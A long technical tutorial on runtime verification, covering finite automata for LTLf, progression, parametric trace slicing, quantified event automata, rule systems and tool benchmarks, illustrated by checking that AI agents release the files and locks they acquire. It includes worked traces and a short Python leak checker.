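A program can compute the four verdicts by translating the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and exactly one next state for each event. The automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, so the rule is satisfied if the current state is accepting and violated otherwise. The verdict is permanent if it is the same in every state reachable from the current one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses this translation to supervise language-model agents.

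### Violations that are settled early

Two rules can become impossible to satisfy together while each can still be satisfied on its own. Winkler and colleagues use the example of a number x that must rise at every step and must at some point equal 2. After the values 0 and 3, x can satisfy the first rule by continuing to rise, or the second by falling to 2. It cannot do both, so the combined rule is permanently violated after two steps.

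The same can happen with a file. Suppose the host program can withdraw A's permission to call the closing tool, and a second rule, G(withdraw → G ¬close), forbids A to close f2 from then on. If the withdrawal comes while f2 is open, a monitor for the release rule alone reports "currently violated", as it would for any open file, and a monitor for the withdrawal rule alone reports "currently satisfied". A single monitor for both rules immediately reports a permanent violation, perhaps hours before the session ends and in time for someone else to close the file. This early report depends on the strong until in the release rule. With W instead, a session that never ended would satisfy both rules, so the monitor could not report a permanent violation until `end`.

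Ordinary automata detect the conflict between these file rules if they are built from the combined formula, but they don't detect the one about x. An automaton has no link between "x has risen" and "x equals 2", so after x takes the values 0 and 3, it still has a path to an accepting state. Earlier work fixed this by adding a data structure that tracks which paths are consistent with the numbers, but that structure can be infinite.

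Winkler and colleagues instead rewrite the formula after each event into whatever remains to be satisfied, a technique called progression. For the session-end rule, writing R for the whole formula, it works like this:

```
before any event:   R
after open:         (¬end U close) ∧ R
after use:          (¬end U close) ∧ R
after close:        R
after open, end:    false
```

After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule twice. The first rewrite assumes that the trace ends here and shows whether the rule is currently satisfied. The second assumes that the trace continues. A solver then checks whether any continuation could satisfy what remains of the rule or, if the rule is satisfied so far, whether any could violate it. In the example with x, after the value 3, x must next exceed 3, keep rising and at some point equal 2. The solver finds that no continuation can meet all these conditions.

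In their tests, each method had 180 seconds for each pair of a formula and a trace. On 3,637 pairs based on logs of business processes, automata finished 2,621, progression finished 3,535, and running both in parallel finished 3,577. Automata were about twice as fast where both methods succeeded, and their failures came almost entirely from building the automaton. On 36 problems with arithmetic, progression finished 32 and automata finished 19. No method can work for all arithmetic rules, because the problem is undecidable in general.

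A rule for one file doesn't need progression, because its automaton is small and quick to build. Progression becomes attractive when a policy joins dozens of rules into one formula, or when rules compare numbers such as spending and budget.

### The same rule as an expression and a machine

Programmers who find temporal operators unfamiliar can write the finite-trace release rule, G(open → F close), as a regular expression. Below, `;` means "followed by", `+` means "or", `*` means "any number of times", and `any` matches every event:

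```
(¬open)*  +  any* ; close ; (¬open)*
```

The rule holds if A never opens the file, or if there is a `close` with no `open` after it. The expression that De Giacomo and Vardi print for this pattern, written with the names used here, is `any* ; (¬open + any* ; close)`. It is too permissive because it accepts any trace that ends in an event other than `open`, such as `open, use`. Since a published paper can contain a mistake like this, it makes sense to test even a one-line rule on a few short traces before relying on it.

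The session-end rule also fits into a machine with three states. In `idle` A does not hold the file, in `held` A does, and `error` is a permanent violation. Each cell gives the next state:

| State | open | use | close | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | held | idle (1) | idle (2) | idle |
| held | held (3) | held | idle | error |
| error | error | error | error | error |

For f2, the machine moves to `held` at second 5 and to `error` at second 30. For f1, it moves to `held` and then back to `idle`, where it stays.

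As it stands, the machine checks only release. Changing a numbered cell to `error` adds another rule. Cell 1 forbids use after close, cell 2 forbids a close without an open, and cell 3 forbids a double open. Cell 1 also forbids use before the first open, because `idle` covers both a file that A has closed and one that A never opened. Forbidding only one of these uses would require a fourth state, though that seems unlikely to be useful.

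With all three changes, the finished sessions that pass are exactly those that match `(open ; use* ; close)* ; end`. The corresponding formulas are longer:

```
no use before open:     ¬use W open
no use after close:     G(close → (¬use W open))
no double open:         G(open → X(¬open W close))
no close without open:  (¬close W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬close W open))
```

The X in the third formula moves the check to the event after the `open`. Without it, the `open` that triggers the rule would itself break the rule. On finite traces, X has to be the weak next operator. Otherwise, a trace that stops right after an `open` would count as a double open.

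For a single resource, the table is easier to review than the formulas because anyone can check its twelve cells. Formulas are better for rules that connect different events, such as the rule about withdrawn permission, because an author can join two formulas with ∧ and have a program build the combined machine.

### Locks that need a counter or a stack

Finite automata can express slightly more than LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of traces with an even number of events, which an automaton can recognize but no LTLf formula can describe. The same limit applies to a tool that locks and unlocks a door with the same `toggle` call. If the door starts unlocked, it is unlocked at the end of the session only after an even number of toggles. A two-state automaton can check this, and so can a formula in LDLf, De Giacomo and Vardi's extension of LTLf that allows regular expressions inside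 formulas. It is easier still to have the recorder log whether each toggle locked or unlocked the door.

A finite automaton cannot express the rule for a re-entrant lock, which its holder may take again and which becomes free only after as many unlocks as locks. An agent takes such a lock twice when one tool takes L1 and then calls a second tool that also takes L1. If the three-state machine forbids double opens, it reports an error at the legitimate second lock. If it allows them, it returns to `idle` at the first unlock, while the agent still holds L1.

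A machine with more states can track more locks, but no finite number of states is enough to check that every lock has its unlock by the end of the session. Consider k + 1 traces, containing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k locks in a row. A machine with k states must be in the same state after two of these traces, which have i and j locks, where i is less than j. If i unlocks and an `end` are then added to both, the first session is clean and the second has leaked, but the machine gives them the same verdict.

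A counter fixes this if it goes up at each lock, goes down at each unlock, and must be zero at `end`. If locks are never nested more than N deep, a machine with N + 2 states also works, with one state for each depth from 0 to N plus `error`. If the recorder numbers acquisitions as described earlier, each acquisition counts as a separate resource, and the three-state machine is enough for each one.

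An agent that takes nested locks, such as one on a folder and then one on a file inside it, may have to release the latest lock first. Nested `with` blocks in Python release locks in this order automatically, but separate tool calls don't. Counters can't check the order, because they hold the same values whichever lock the agent took first. The monitor needs a stack, which is a list where it adds each new lock and can remove only the latest. An unlock that names any other lock is a violation.

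If the set of locks is fixed and an agent may not take a lock it already holds, a finite automaton could in principle replace the stack. It would need one state for each order in which the agent could have taken the locks it holds. For ten locks, that makes 9,864,101 states plus `error`, whereas the stack would hold at most ten names.

This table's last column gives the earliest moment a monitor can be sure of a violation when it checks only that rule.

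| Rule | Formula or device | Class | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every open has a later close | G(open → F close) | Liveness | Never on an unending trace; when the trace stops in LTLf |
| Close before the session ends, and always close | G(open → (¬end U close)) | Safety and liveness parts | At `end`; never if the session never ends |
| No session end while the file is open | G(open → (¬end W close)) | Safety | At `end` |
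| No use before the first open | ¬use W open | Safety | At the use |
| No use after close | G(close → (¬use W open)) | Safety | At the use |
| No double open | G(open → X(¬open W close)) | Safety | At the second open |
| No close without open | (¬close W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬close W open)) | Safety | At the unmatched close |
| Re-entrant lock fully released by the session's end | Counter | Safety | At `end` |
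| Nested locks released in reverse order | Stack | Safety | At the first unlock out of order |

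## Extending the rule to every resource

The three-state machine for f2 works only if it receives f2's events and no others. An agent often holds several resources at once, and nobody can list their names before the session starts. The table shows what happens if one machine receives A's file events from the example log, with the file names removed, and then the end of A's session.

| Second | Event | State if the rule allows double opens | State if it forbids them |
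|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | open | held | held |
| 5 | open | held | error |
| 8 | close | idle | error |
| 30 | end | idle | error |

The version that allows double opens misses the leak of f2. The stricter version reports a double open, even though A opened each file only once. A counter would end at one, which shows that A leaked a file but not which one. If A closed f1 twice and never closed f2, the counter would end at zero and miss the leak.

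A larger machine could track both files, with one state for each combination of open and closed. Ten files would need 1,024 states, and someone would have to rebuild the machine whenever the agent used a file with a new name.

### Trace slicing

It is simpler to run a separate copy of the small machine for each file. Roşu and Chen (2012), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, worked out the theory. The author of a rule first writes it as if there were only one file, and then puts the variables in front. Roşu and Chen write the result as ΛX. P, where P is the rule for one file and X is the set of variables. With a for the agent and r for the resource, the session-end rule becomes:

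```
Λ a, r .  G(acquire → (¬end U release))
```

P can be a temporal formula, a regular expression or a state machine, because the method only needs a monitor that reads a plain sequence of event names.

The method splits the trace into slices, one for each binding. Every event has a name and carries a binding of its own. For example, acquire(A, f1) has the name `acquire` and the binding [a ↦ A, r ↦ f1]. Barringer, Falcone and colleagues, in *Quantified Event Automata*, define the slice of a trace τ for a binding θ, written τ ↓ θ, as follows:

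```
ε ↓ θ             =  ε
(e(θ') . τ) ↓ θ   =  e . (τ ↓ θ)    if θ' ⊑ θ
                     τ ↓ θ          otherwise
```

Here ε is the empty trace, and θ' ⊑ θ means that θ contains every assignment in θ'. The program reads the trace, keeps the name of each event whose data are all contained in θ, and drops the rest.

Their example is the rule that opening and closing must alternate for every file f, or (open(f).close(f))* as a regular expression. The trace is open(1).close(2).close(1), and the slices grow like this:

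| Event | Slice for f = 1 | Slice for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| open(1) | open | empty |
| close(2) | open | close |
| close(1) | open.close | close |

The slice for file 1 matches the expression. The slice for file 2 has a close without an open, so the trace violates the rule. A single monitor that ignored the file numbers would have paired the faulty close(2) with open(1) and reported a violation one event too late, at the valid close(1).

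For each binding, a monitor needs to store only the current state of one small machine, not the slice. The data in each new event determine which machines to update.

The event end(A) names an agent but no file. Its binding [a ↦ A] is part of both [a ↦ A, r ↦ f1] and [a ↦ A, r ↦ f2], so `end` goes into both slices. The slice for f1 is then `acquire, release, end`, and the slice for f2 is `acquire, end`, which breaks the rule.

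Monitoring gets harder when the event with fewer variables comes first. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to acquire anything after its session has ended, and the trace is end(A), acquire(A, f3). When end(A) arrives, the monitor has no machine for f3 because f3 has not appeared yet. But the slice for A and f3 has to begin with `end`, or the monitor will miss the violation. The monitor therefore also keeps a machine for the partial binding [a ↦ A] and copies its state when f3 appears. In general, a new binding starts with the state of the largest existing binding that it extends, a principle called maximality. Early versions of JavaMOP, a monitoring tool for Java programs, could not do this and handled only traces in which the first event of each slice supplied a value for every variable.

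### What slicing cannot express

In 2012, Barringer and colleagues pointed out three limits of this method. One is that each event name can have only one list of variables. A rule cannot mention both acquire(a, r) and acquire(b, r), because the event acquire(A, L1) could then bind either a or b to A. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) includes this restriction in its definition, which allows at most one signature per event name.

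Slicing also fixes the value of every variable within a slice. In an auction where each bid on an item must exceed the previous one, the item can stay fixed but the amount has to change. If the monitor slices by both, bids of 5 and 10 go into different slices, and no machine compares them.

Finally, slicing requires the rule to hold for every binding, so an author cannot write "there is at least one". Barringer and colleagues give the example of an election in which every voter must belong to some party and rank all of that party's candidates.

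Roşu and Chen deliberately accept a related restriction by placing variables only in front of the whole rule. They argue that nesting variables inside a rule makes it harder to understand and slower to monitor.

### Event automata

Barringer and colleagues remove the three limits in two steps. They first let a state machine store and compare data, and then they add quantifiers. The machine is an event automaton, which has five parts:

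```
Q     a finite set of states
A     a finite set of event patterns, such as acquire(h, L1)
δ     a finite set of transitions (q, b, g, γ, q')
q0    the initial state
F     the accepting states, a subset of Q
```

A pattern may contain fixed values, such as L1, and variables, such as h. The transition (q, b, g, γ, q') leads from state q to state q' when an event matches the pattern b and the guard g, a condition on the variables, is true. The assignment γ then changes the variables.

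At any moment the automaton has a configuration, which consists of its state and the current values of its variables. When an event arrives, the automaton does the following:

1. It looks for a transition from the current state whose pattern matches the event.
2. It copies the event's data into the variables of the pattern, overwriting any old values.
3. It evaluates the guard with the new values.
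4. If the guard is true, it carries out the assignment and moves to the new state.

If no transition passes this test, the configuration stays as it was.

The auction rule for one item, a hat, needs three states. The first bid leads from state 1 to state 2 and sets `max`. In state 2, a bid `new` that is higher than `max` leads back to state 2 and sets `max` to `new`, while an equal or lower bid leads to state 3. States 1 and 2 are accepting.

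| Event | State afterward | max | new |
|---|---|---|---|
| bid(hat, 1) | 2 | 1 | not set |
| bid(hat, 10) | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| bid(hat, 5) | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The automaton rejects the trace because state 3 is not accepting. The same three states could check that the sequence numbers in a lock service's replies always increase.

More than one transition may pass the test, so an automaton can have several runs on one trace. Barringer and colleagues accept the trace if at least one run ends in an accepting state. Reger and Rydeheard (2021), in *From parametric trace slicing to rule systems*, require every run to end in one, which suits automata that describe forbidden behaviour. The automata below have only one run on any trace, so the choice does not affect them.

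### Adding the quantifiers

A quantified event automaton (QEA) is a pair ⟨Λ, E⟩. E is an event automaton, and Λ is a list that marks some of E's variables with "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃). An entry may also have a guard, such as "for all b other than a". Variables outside the list are free, so their values can change while the automaton reads the trace.

A program needs to know which values "for all r" covers. It could hardly try every possible file name, so it takes the values from the trace. The derived domain of a variable x is the set of values that x takes when events in the trace match patterns that contain x:

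```
Dom(τ)(x) = { match(a, b)(x)  :  a is an event in τ,
                                 b is a pattern in A that contains x,
                                 a matches b }
```

For each combination of values from these domains, the program makes a copy of the automaton, written E(θ), and replaces the quantified variables with those values. It then projects the trace onto E(θ) by keeping only the events that match some pattern in it. Unlike a slice, a projection keeps the data in its events, because the free variables may depend on it. Projection also compares events with patterns rather than with one binding, so an event name may occur with several different lists of variables.

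The quantifiers then combine the results from left to right:

```
τ ⊨θ (∀x : g) Λ'.E   iff   for every d in Dom(τ)(x) that satisfies g,
                           τ ⊨ Λ'.E with x = d added to θ
τ ⊨θ (∃x : g) Λ'.E   iff   the same holds for at least one such d
τ ⊨θ E               iff   E(θ) accepts the projection of τ
```

The election rule uses both quantifiers. For every voter, there must be a party such that the voter ranks every candidate of that party. In Barringer and colleagues' example trace, Tom belongs to the red party and Ali to the blue one. Jim and Flo stand for red, and Don stands for blue. Tom ranks Jim, and Ali ranks Don. Two voters, two parties and three candidates make 12 bindings, of which the automaton accepts five. Ali satisfies the rule because the automaton accepts all three bindings of Ali with the blue party. Tom breaks it because he never ranked Flo. The whole trace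 would be acceptable if it had one more event, in which Tom ranks Flo.

### The release rule for all agents and resources

With these definitions the release rule takes three transitions:

```
for all a, for all r

idle  --  acquire(a, r)  -->  held
held  --  release(a, r)  -->  idle
held  --  end(a)         -->  error

initial state: idle          accepting state: idle
```

The program that feeds the log to the monitor has to translate the event names first. It changes `open`, `lock` and `grant` to `acquire`, and `close`, `unlock` and `revoke` to `release`. It leaves out refused requests.

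For A's four file events, the domain of a is {A} and the domain of r is {f1, f2}. The copy for f1 goes from `idle` to `held` and back to `idle`, where it stays when the session ends. The copy for f2 goes to `held` and then to `error`. The monitor can report the failing binding, [a ↦ A, r ↦ f2], which shows that agent A leaked file f2.

Plain slicing could also handle this rule, because each event name has one list of variables, both variables keep their values, and both quantifiers are "for all".

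The definition requires a copy of the automaton for every pair of an agent and a resource, even if they never interact. A hundred agents and ten thousand files would need a million copies. Reger and Rydeheard describe when a monitor can leave out a binding without changing which traces it accepts. For the release rule, a pair in `idle` carries no information, so the monitor needs to store a pair only from when the agent acquires the resource until it releases it. Memory use then depends on how many resources are held or leaked, not on how many appear in the log. Reger and Rydeheard cite measurements of JavaMOP in which one technique of this kind cut monitoring overhead by about 20 percent in common cases, and a combination of several often halved it.

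Because the rule quantifies over the agent, it counts a release only if the agent that acquired the resource makes it. If A hands f2 to B and B closes it, the copy for A and f2 is still in `held` when A's session ends, and the monitor reports a leak. A team that allows such transfers can have the recorder write two events for each transfer, a release by the old holder and an acquisition by the new one.

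### The exclusive-lock rule

The rule "at most one agent holds a lock at a time" needs a variable whose value can change, because the lock stays the same while its holder changes. The lock r is therefore quantified, and the holder h is a free variable. A second free variable, x, stands for whichever agent acts next.

```
for all r

free  --  acquire(h, r)            -->  held
held  --  release(x, r)  if x = h  -->  free
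held  --  acquire(x, r)  if x ≠ h  -->  error

initial state: free          accepting states: free, held
```

When A takes L1, the automaton stores A in h. When A releases L1, x becomes A, the guard is true and the lock is free. When B then takes L1, the automaton stores B in h. If B had taken L1 while A still held it, x would have been B and h would have been A, so the automaton would have moved to `error`. Barringer and colleagues use an automaton with the same structure for a rule about philosophers who must not talk at the same time.

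Plain slicing cannot express this rule. If the monitor slices by agent and lock, A's events with L1 go into one slice and B's into another, so neither slice shows the conflict. Naming both agents in the rule would require two parameter lists for `acquire`, (h, r) and (x, r), which slicing does not allow.

If the monitor slices by lock alone, without the agents' names, it can detect two acquisitions in a row but can't distinguish a conflict between two agents from one agent legitimately taking a re-entrant lock twice. It also can't check whether the agent that released a lock was the one that held it.

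A QEA could avoid free variables here by quantifying over both agents: for all r, a, and b, where b is not a, b must not acquire r while a holds it. This version is correct but inefficient. With ten agents and a hundred locks, it has 9,000 bindings, while the version with a free holder has 100.

A free variable can also serve as the counter that re-entrant locks need. In the release rule, n can hold the current depth:

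```
for all a, for all r

idle  --  acquire(a, r)            n := 1      -->  held
held  --  acquire(a, r)            n := n + 1  -->  held
held  --  release(a, r)  if n > 1  n := n - 1  -->  held
held  --  release(a, r)  if n = 1              -->  idle
held  --  end(a)                               -->  error
```

*MARQ*, a paper by Reger, Cuenca Cruz and Rydeheard on a monitoring tool for QEA, uses a counter in the same way. Its automaton stores the size of a collection, subtracts one each time the program fetches an element, and fails if the program tries to fetch more elements than the collection contains.

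### Strong and weak verdicts

So far, the quantifiers apply only to a finished trace. For a trace that is still growing, Barringer and colleagues use four verdicts. Strong success and strong failure are final, while weak success and weak failure are the verdicts that would hold if the trace stopped now. These four correspond to the permanent and current verdicts that Winkler and colleagues use for formulas, but the quantifiers add further conditions.

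The calculation starts by classifying single states. As with the automata for LTLf, a state is strongly successful if every state reachable from it is accepting, and strongly failing if none is. In the release rule, `error` is strongly failing because no transition leaves it. `held` is not accepting, but it is only weakly failing because a release leads back to `idle`.

If all quantifiers are "for all", the whole rule strongly fails when one binding is in a strongly failing state. If all are "there exists", the rule strongly succeeds when one binding is in a strongly successful state. With a mixture, the monitor can give only weak verdicts. For example, under the rule "every agent has some supervisor who approved it", an unapproved agent may still get a supervisor's approval, and a new unapproved agent may appear at any time.

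For A's files, the verdicts develop like this:

| Event | State for f1 | State for f2 | Verdict on the whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | no binding | no binding | weak success |
| acquire(A, f1) | held | no binding | weak failure |
| acquire(A, f2) | held | held | weak failure |
| release(A, f1) | idle | held | weak failure |
| end(A) | idle | error | strong failure |

The release rule can never reach strong success, however carefully the agents behave, since the next event may name a new file.

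If the monitor reports only the overall verdict, a strong failure hides later failures. Once A has leaked f2, ten more leaks by other agents leave the verdict unchanged. The tool from Reger and colleagues therefore has an option to remove the offending binding, or roll back its state, and continue. The option is off by default but worth turning on for a log with many agents. Alternatively, the team can have the tool print the state of every binding at the end.

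### Unmatched events and unnamed resources

Some mistakes in a QEA make it accept traces that it should reject, so nobody gets an alarm that would reveal them. One comes from the treatment of events that match no transition. Suppose an author wants to forbid the use of a file that the agent does not hold, and adds this line to the release rule:

```
held  --  use(a, r)  -->  held
```

The drawing seems to allow `use` only in `held`. But if A uses f3 without opening it, the copy for f3 is in `idle`, finds no matching transition and stays there. `idle` is accepting, so the rule passes. The author has to draw the error explicitly:

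```
idle  --  use(a, r)  -->  error
```

Barringer and colleagues chose this behaviour so that rule writers don't have to write transitions for events irrelevant to the rule. Later work lets rule writers choose the behaviour for each state. In the diagrams in *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (Kassem and Falcone, 2019), round states ignore unmatched events and square states treat them as failures.

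Their example is the rule that, for every i, e1(i) must come before e2(i). State 1 is square, and e1(i) leads from it to state 2, which is round. Both states are accepting. In the trace e1(I1), e2(I2), e2(I1), e1(I2), I2's events are in the wrong order. State 1 has no transition for e2(I2), so the automaton correctly fails. If state 1 were round, the automaton would have skipped e2(I2), moved to state 2 at e1(I2) and accepted the trace.

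Making every state square would cause the opposite mistake. If `idle` were square in the release rule, it would have no transition for end(a), so every agent that had released its files properly would fail at the end of its session. If the rule is written as a full table with a cell for each state and event, like the one for the three-state machine, the author has to decide every case.

Derived domains cause a different kind of silent pass. A resource that no event names never enters the domain, so the monitor never makes a copy of the automaton for it. If the domain is empty, any "for all" rule is true and any "there exists" rule is false. If the recorder loses A's events for f2, the rule passes. If someone misspells `acquire` in the rule, no acquisition matches, no copy leaves `idle`, and every log passes.

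One published rule with this property, an example that Reger and Rydeheard use, requires a sender to wait for every receiver to acknowledge a message before it sends again. The rule defines receivers as the objects that acknowledge messages, so an object that never acknowledges one never counts as a receiver, and the sender can send again without waiting for it. If the object sends its first acknowledgement after the sender has sent twice, it enters the domain only then, and the monitor reports a violation that began two messages earlier.

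The remedy is an event that identifies the resource independently of the agent's own calls. For example, the host program could write found(a, r) for each resource that a remote service still lists under the session's tag. A transition from `idle` to `error` on found(a, r) would catch a disk that no tool reply mentioned, or a release that the log records as successful but that did not work. A simpler precaution is for the monitor to print the number of acquisitions it matched next to its verdict. If a session opened forty files and the monitor reports a pass with no matched acquisitions, the recorder is probably broken or the rule misspelled.

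### The release rule in temporal logic

First-order temporal logic adds variables and quantifiers to LTL, so an author can put them directly into the session-end formula:

```
∀a ∀r  G( acquire(a, r) → (¬end(a) U release(a, r)) )
```

Bartocci and colleagues list several ways to interpret the quantifiers, including ordinary quantification and quantification over only the values present in the data. The choice makes no difference for this formula. If no event names a resource r, the condition acquire(a, r) is false everywhere, so the formula holds for r. Switching from automata to logic therefore does not let a monitor check the rule for unrecorded resources.

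Monitors for this logic often do not accept "until" without a time limit. The temporal logic that Havelund, Reger and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Events that Carry Data*, present looks only at the past, apart from an outermost "always". The release rule then has to start from the end of the session and look back. It needs the operator S ("since"), where p S q means that q was true at this event or an earlier one, and p has been true at every event after that:

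```
G ∀a ∀r ( end(a) → ¬( ¬release(a, r) S acquire(a, r) ) )
```

The part in the inner brackets means that a acquired r and has not released it since. The whole formula forbids this at the end of a's session. It detects the same leaks as the version with "until", but the monitor can evaluate it without waiting for future events.

Some monitors also accept operators that refer to a limited period in the future, as in "a releases r within one hour". At the end of a log, the method in *Monitoring Events that Carry Data* adds a dummy event with a very late timestamp, so that every open deadline expires. This works well for a finished session, but if a log broke off ten seconds after an acquisition, the monitor would report a violation even though the release was not yet due.

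Unlike QEA, this logic allows quantifiers inside a formula. For the rule "whenever an agent receives a credential, some manager has approved it", the temporal formula can put "some manager" after "whenever", so a different manager may approve each grant. In a QEA, "there exists a manager" refers to one manager for the whole trace. Making the manager a free variable often avoids the problem, and Reger and Rydeheard report that specification writers rarely need existential quantifiers that free variables can't replace.

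### The release rule as a set of facts

A rule system stores facts and rewrites them as events arrive. In the notation of Reger and Rydeheard, with `!` for "not", the release rule looks like this:

```
Start       { acquire(a, r), !Held(a, r)  →  Held(a, r), Start }
Held(a, r)  { release(a, r)  →  (nothing)
              end(a)         →  Leak(a, r) }
Leak(a, r)  { }

initial fact: Start          bad facts: Held, Leak
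```

A fact disappears when one of its rules fires, unless the right-hand side puts it back. That is why `Start` appears on the right of its own rule. The trace is acceptable if no bad fact remains at the end. For A's files, the stored facts are:

```
acquire(A, f1)    Start, Held(A, f1)
acquire(A, f2)    Start, Held(A, f1), Held(A, f2)
release(A, f1)    Start, Held(A, f2)
end(A)            Start, Leak(A, f2)
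```

Many programmers will find this version the easiest to follow, because the facts are a list of what each agent still holds. It also makes the domain explicit, since a pair enters the store only when A acquires a file, whereas in a QEA the monitoring algorithm creates the bindings implicitly. For rules with several variables, the explicit bookkeeping becomes a burden. The broadcast rule, for example, is much longer as a rule system than as a QEA, because the author has to collect the senders and receivers by hand.

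Rule systems can express more than the form of QEA that Reger and Rydeheard study, which has no existential quantifiers. Their example concerns the order in which programs take locks. Suppose program A holds lock L1 and waits for L2, B holds L2 and waits for L3, and C holds L3 and waits for L1. None of them can continue. A QEA with three quantified locks could describe this cycle, but other cycles may involve more locks. A rule system can follow a chain of any length because it can derive new facts from old ones. *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification* identifies a gap in what first-order LTL can express and closes it by adding rules to the logic.

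The extra power of rule systems makes monitoring slower. Reger and Rydeheard say that the monitoring algorithm for QEA is highly efficient and the one for rule systems is not. They wrote a program that translates a QEA into rules, and compared the result with handwritten rules for a property of Java collections. On a trace of 113,333 events, the handwritten rules took 55.6 seconds and the translated rules took 175.4 seconds. After the translator removed redundant bindings, the translated rules took 53.1 seconds. These times come from a direct implementation of the definitions, not an optimized tool, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

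Havelund and Reger (*Specification of Parametric Monitors*, 2015) compared QEA with a rule system called LogFire by writing properties from a 2014 tool competition in both. They asked how easy the properties are to write, which is the right question for a team that will need to change its rules regularly.

Some languages have a short form for exactly this kind of rule. Runtime Monitoring Language's *Resource management verification* gives a pattern for resources that several users may hold at once:

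```
Main = {let rid; acquire(rid) (Main | use(rid)* release(rid))}?;
```

`let rid` introduces a new variable, `|` allows two sequences to interleave, and `?` makes the whole expression optional. Each acquisition starts a sequence that must end with a release, while another copy of `Main` matches the other events in the trace. If A acquires f1 twice, the pattern requires two releases, but the three-transition QEA accepts one because `held` has no transition for a second acquisition, which therefore changes nothing.

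The choice also depends on which tools are still maintained. The QEA tool from Reger and colleagues won the tracks for finished logs and for running Java programs in the 2014 competition, but gitmoss.fyi's *QEA* (2025), a directory entry, lists it as unmaintained and last updated in 2019. Temporal logic has newer tools. *TimelyMon*, by Reese, Silva and Traytel, presents a monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits that accepts events out of order, which would help if A and B ran on different machines. A team may not need a tool for the two rules built here. The release rule needs a dictionary mapping each agent-resource pair to a state, the exclusive-lock rule needs one mapping each lock to its holder, and both fit into a few dozen lines of ordinary code.

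## Checking a finished log

A program can check the release rule against a stored log in one pass. It never has to go back, because the state of each binding already reflects everything in the earlier events that matters to the rule. For each event, the program does the following:

1. It matches the event against the rule's patterns, which here are acquire(a, r), release(a, r) and end(a). If none fits, it skips the event.
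2. It finds the stored bindings that contain the event's data. If the event brings in a new agent or resource, the program first creates the bindings that the new value makes possible. For the release rule these all start in `idle`, because nothing an agent does before it acquires a resource changes the state.
3. It moves each binding it found along the matching transition. A binding without one stays where it is.
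4. It combines the states according to the quantifiers. The release rule has to hold for all agents and resources, so one binding in `error` is enough for a final violation.

In the example log, the program skips the two start events, the use of c7, and B's refused request. It translates the other eight events into acquire, release, and end. The table shows the states after events 5, 9, and 12, and a dash means the binding doesn't exist yet.

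| Binding | Event 5 (second 5) | Event 9 (second 13) | Event 12 (second 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, f1 | held | idle | idle |
| A, f2 | held | held | error |
| A, L1 | held | idle | idle |
| A, c7 | – | – | error |
| B, f1 | – | idle | idle |
| B, f2 | – | idle | idle |
| B, L1 | – | held | held |
| B, c7 | – | – | idle |

B's session started at second 1, but B still has no bindings after event 5 because the rule has no pattern for start events. B gets its first binding when it obtains L1 at second 13.

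The last event, end(A), affects all four of A's bindings and moves two of them, those for f2 and c7, to `error`. A leaked both resources, so the rule has permanently failed. B still holds L1, but the log contains no end(B), so the program should list this binding as undecided, not as a third leak.

The definition calls for eight bindings, but a program can store far fewer if it keeps only what each agent currently holds. This is the whole check in Python:

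```python
held = {}
for second, name, agent, resource in events:
    if name == "acquire":
        held.setdefault(agent, {}).setdefault(resource, second)
    elif name == "release":
        held.get(agent, {}).pop(resource, None)
    elif name == "end":
        for r, since in held.pop(agent, {}).items():
            print("leaked:", agent, r, "held since second", since)
for agent, resources in held.items():
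    for r, since in resources.items():
        print("undecided:", agent, r, "held since second", since)
```

For the example log it prints:

```
leaked: A f2 held since second 5
leaked: A c7 held since second 20
undecided: B L1 held since second 13
```

It never stores more than three resources at once.

### What makes checking fast or slow

The Python program groups resources by agent so that it can find everything A holds as soon as end(A) arrives. If it kept all pairs in one list, it would have to search the whole list at every event. The grouping is an index, a structure that maps an event's data directly to the relevant bindings, and indexing affects speed more than anything else.

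Reger and colleagues measured the effect of indexing with MarQ, their tool for QEA. In the rule they checked, a program requests a resource, the system grants or denies it, and so on until the program cancels it. On a log of a million events and 5,000 resources, MarQ took 96 seconds without an index and 0.2 seconds with one. Removing support for features that the rule didn't use, such as free variables, cut the time to 0.1 seconds.

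Those faster versions worked only for rules with one quantified variable, and the release rule has two. Someone writing the rule can avoid this limit by quantifying only over agents and keeping each agent's resources in a set, as the Python program does.

Using fewer quantified variables also limits the number of bindings. If the variables take d1, d2, ..., dn different values in the log, there can be up to d1 × d2 × ... × dn bindings. If the release rule also quantified over fifty tasks, checking the example log could require 400 bindings instead of eight.

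Reger and colleagues rewrote several rules to remove a variable. One rule required an object's hash code, a number computed from its contents, to stay the same while the object was in any hashed collection. The first version had variables for both the object and the collection, while the second only counted how many collections each object was in. On four million events, the time fell from 12.3 to 0.9 seconds. A rule writer could do the same for "nobody may delete a file while any agent has it open" by counting the agents that have the file open. Other rules gain less, such as a limit on how much a user may withdraw in 28 days, which became only 1.4 times as fast when they removed the variable for the start of the period.

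A monitor can also save memory by discarding bindings it no longer needs. In a running Java program, MarQ can drop a binding once Java has removed the object from memory, because no later event can involve that object. A log contains no such signal, but the monitor can use end(A) instead if the host program never reuses the name A. It can then discard A's bindings after reporting A's leaks.

The table shows how many seconds four tools took to check finished logs, as Reger and colleagues reported in 2015. The rules come from the 2014 runtime verification competition.

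| Rule | Events | MarQ | MonPoly | RiTHM2 | STePr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of a resource | 10 million | 2.04 | 3,405 | 5.18 | 9.96 |
| Limit on withdrawals | 315,000 | 2.57 | 1.53 | cannot express it | 3.67 |
| Large data chunks followed by a small one | 1.4 million | 3.58 | 8.4 | 0.59 | 8.86 |
| Processes in groups and phases | 823,000 | 0.63 | 2.0 | 2.39 | 2.91 |

No tool was fastest on every rule. MonPoly took almost an hour to check the resource rule, the tested rule most like the release rule. MonPoly cannot express an "eventually" without a time limit, so its users have to set a very long one. It may handle the release rule better if the rule is written to look back from the end of the session.

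In the track for running Java programs, the 2014 judges gave JavaMOP 396.45 points and MarQ 396.51. JavaMOP had lower overhead, while MarQ used less memory. Reger and colleagues reasonably consider the two equally matched, given the small gap in their scores.

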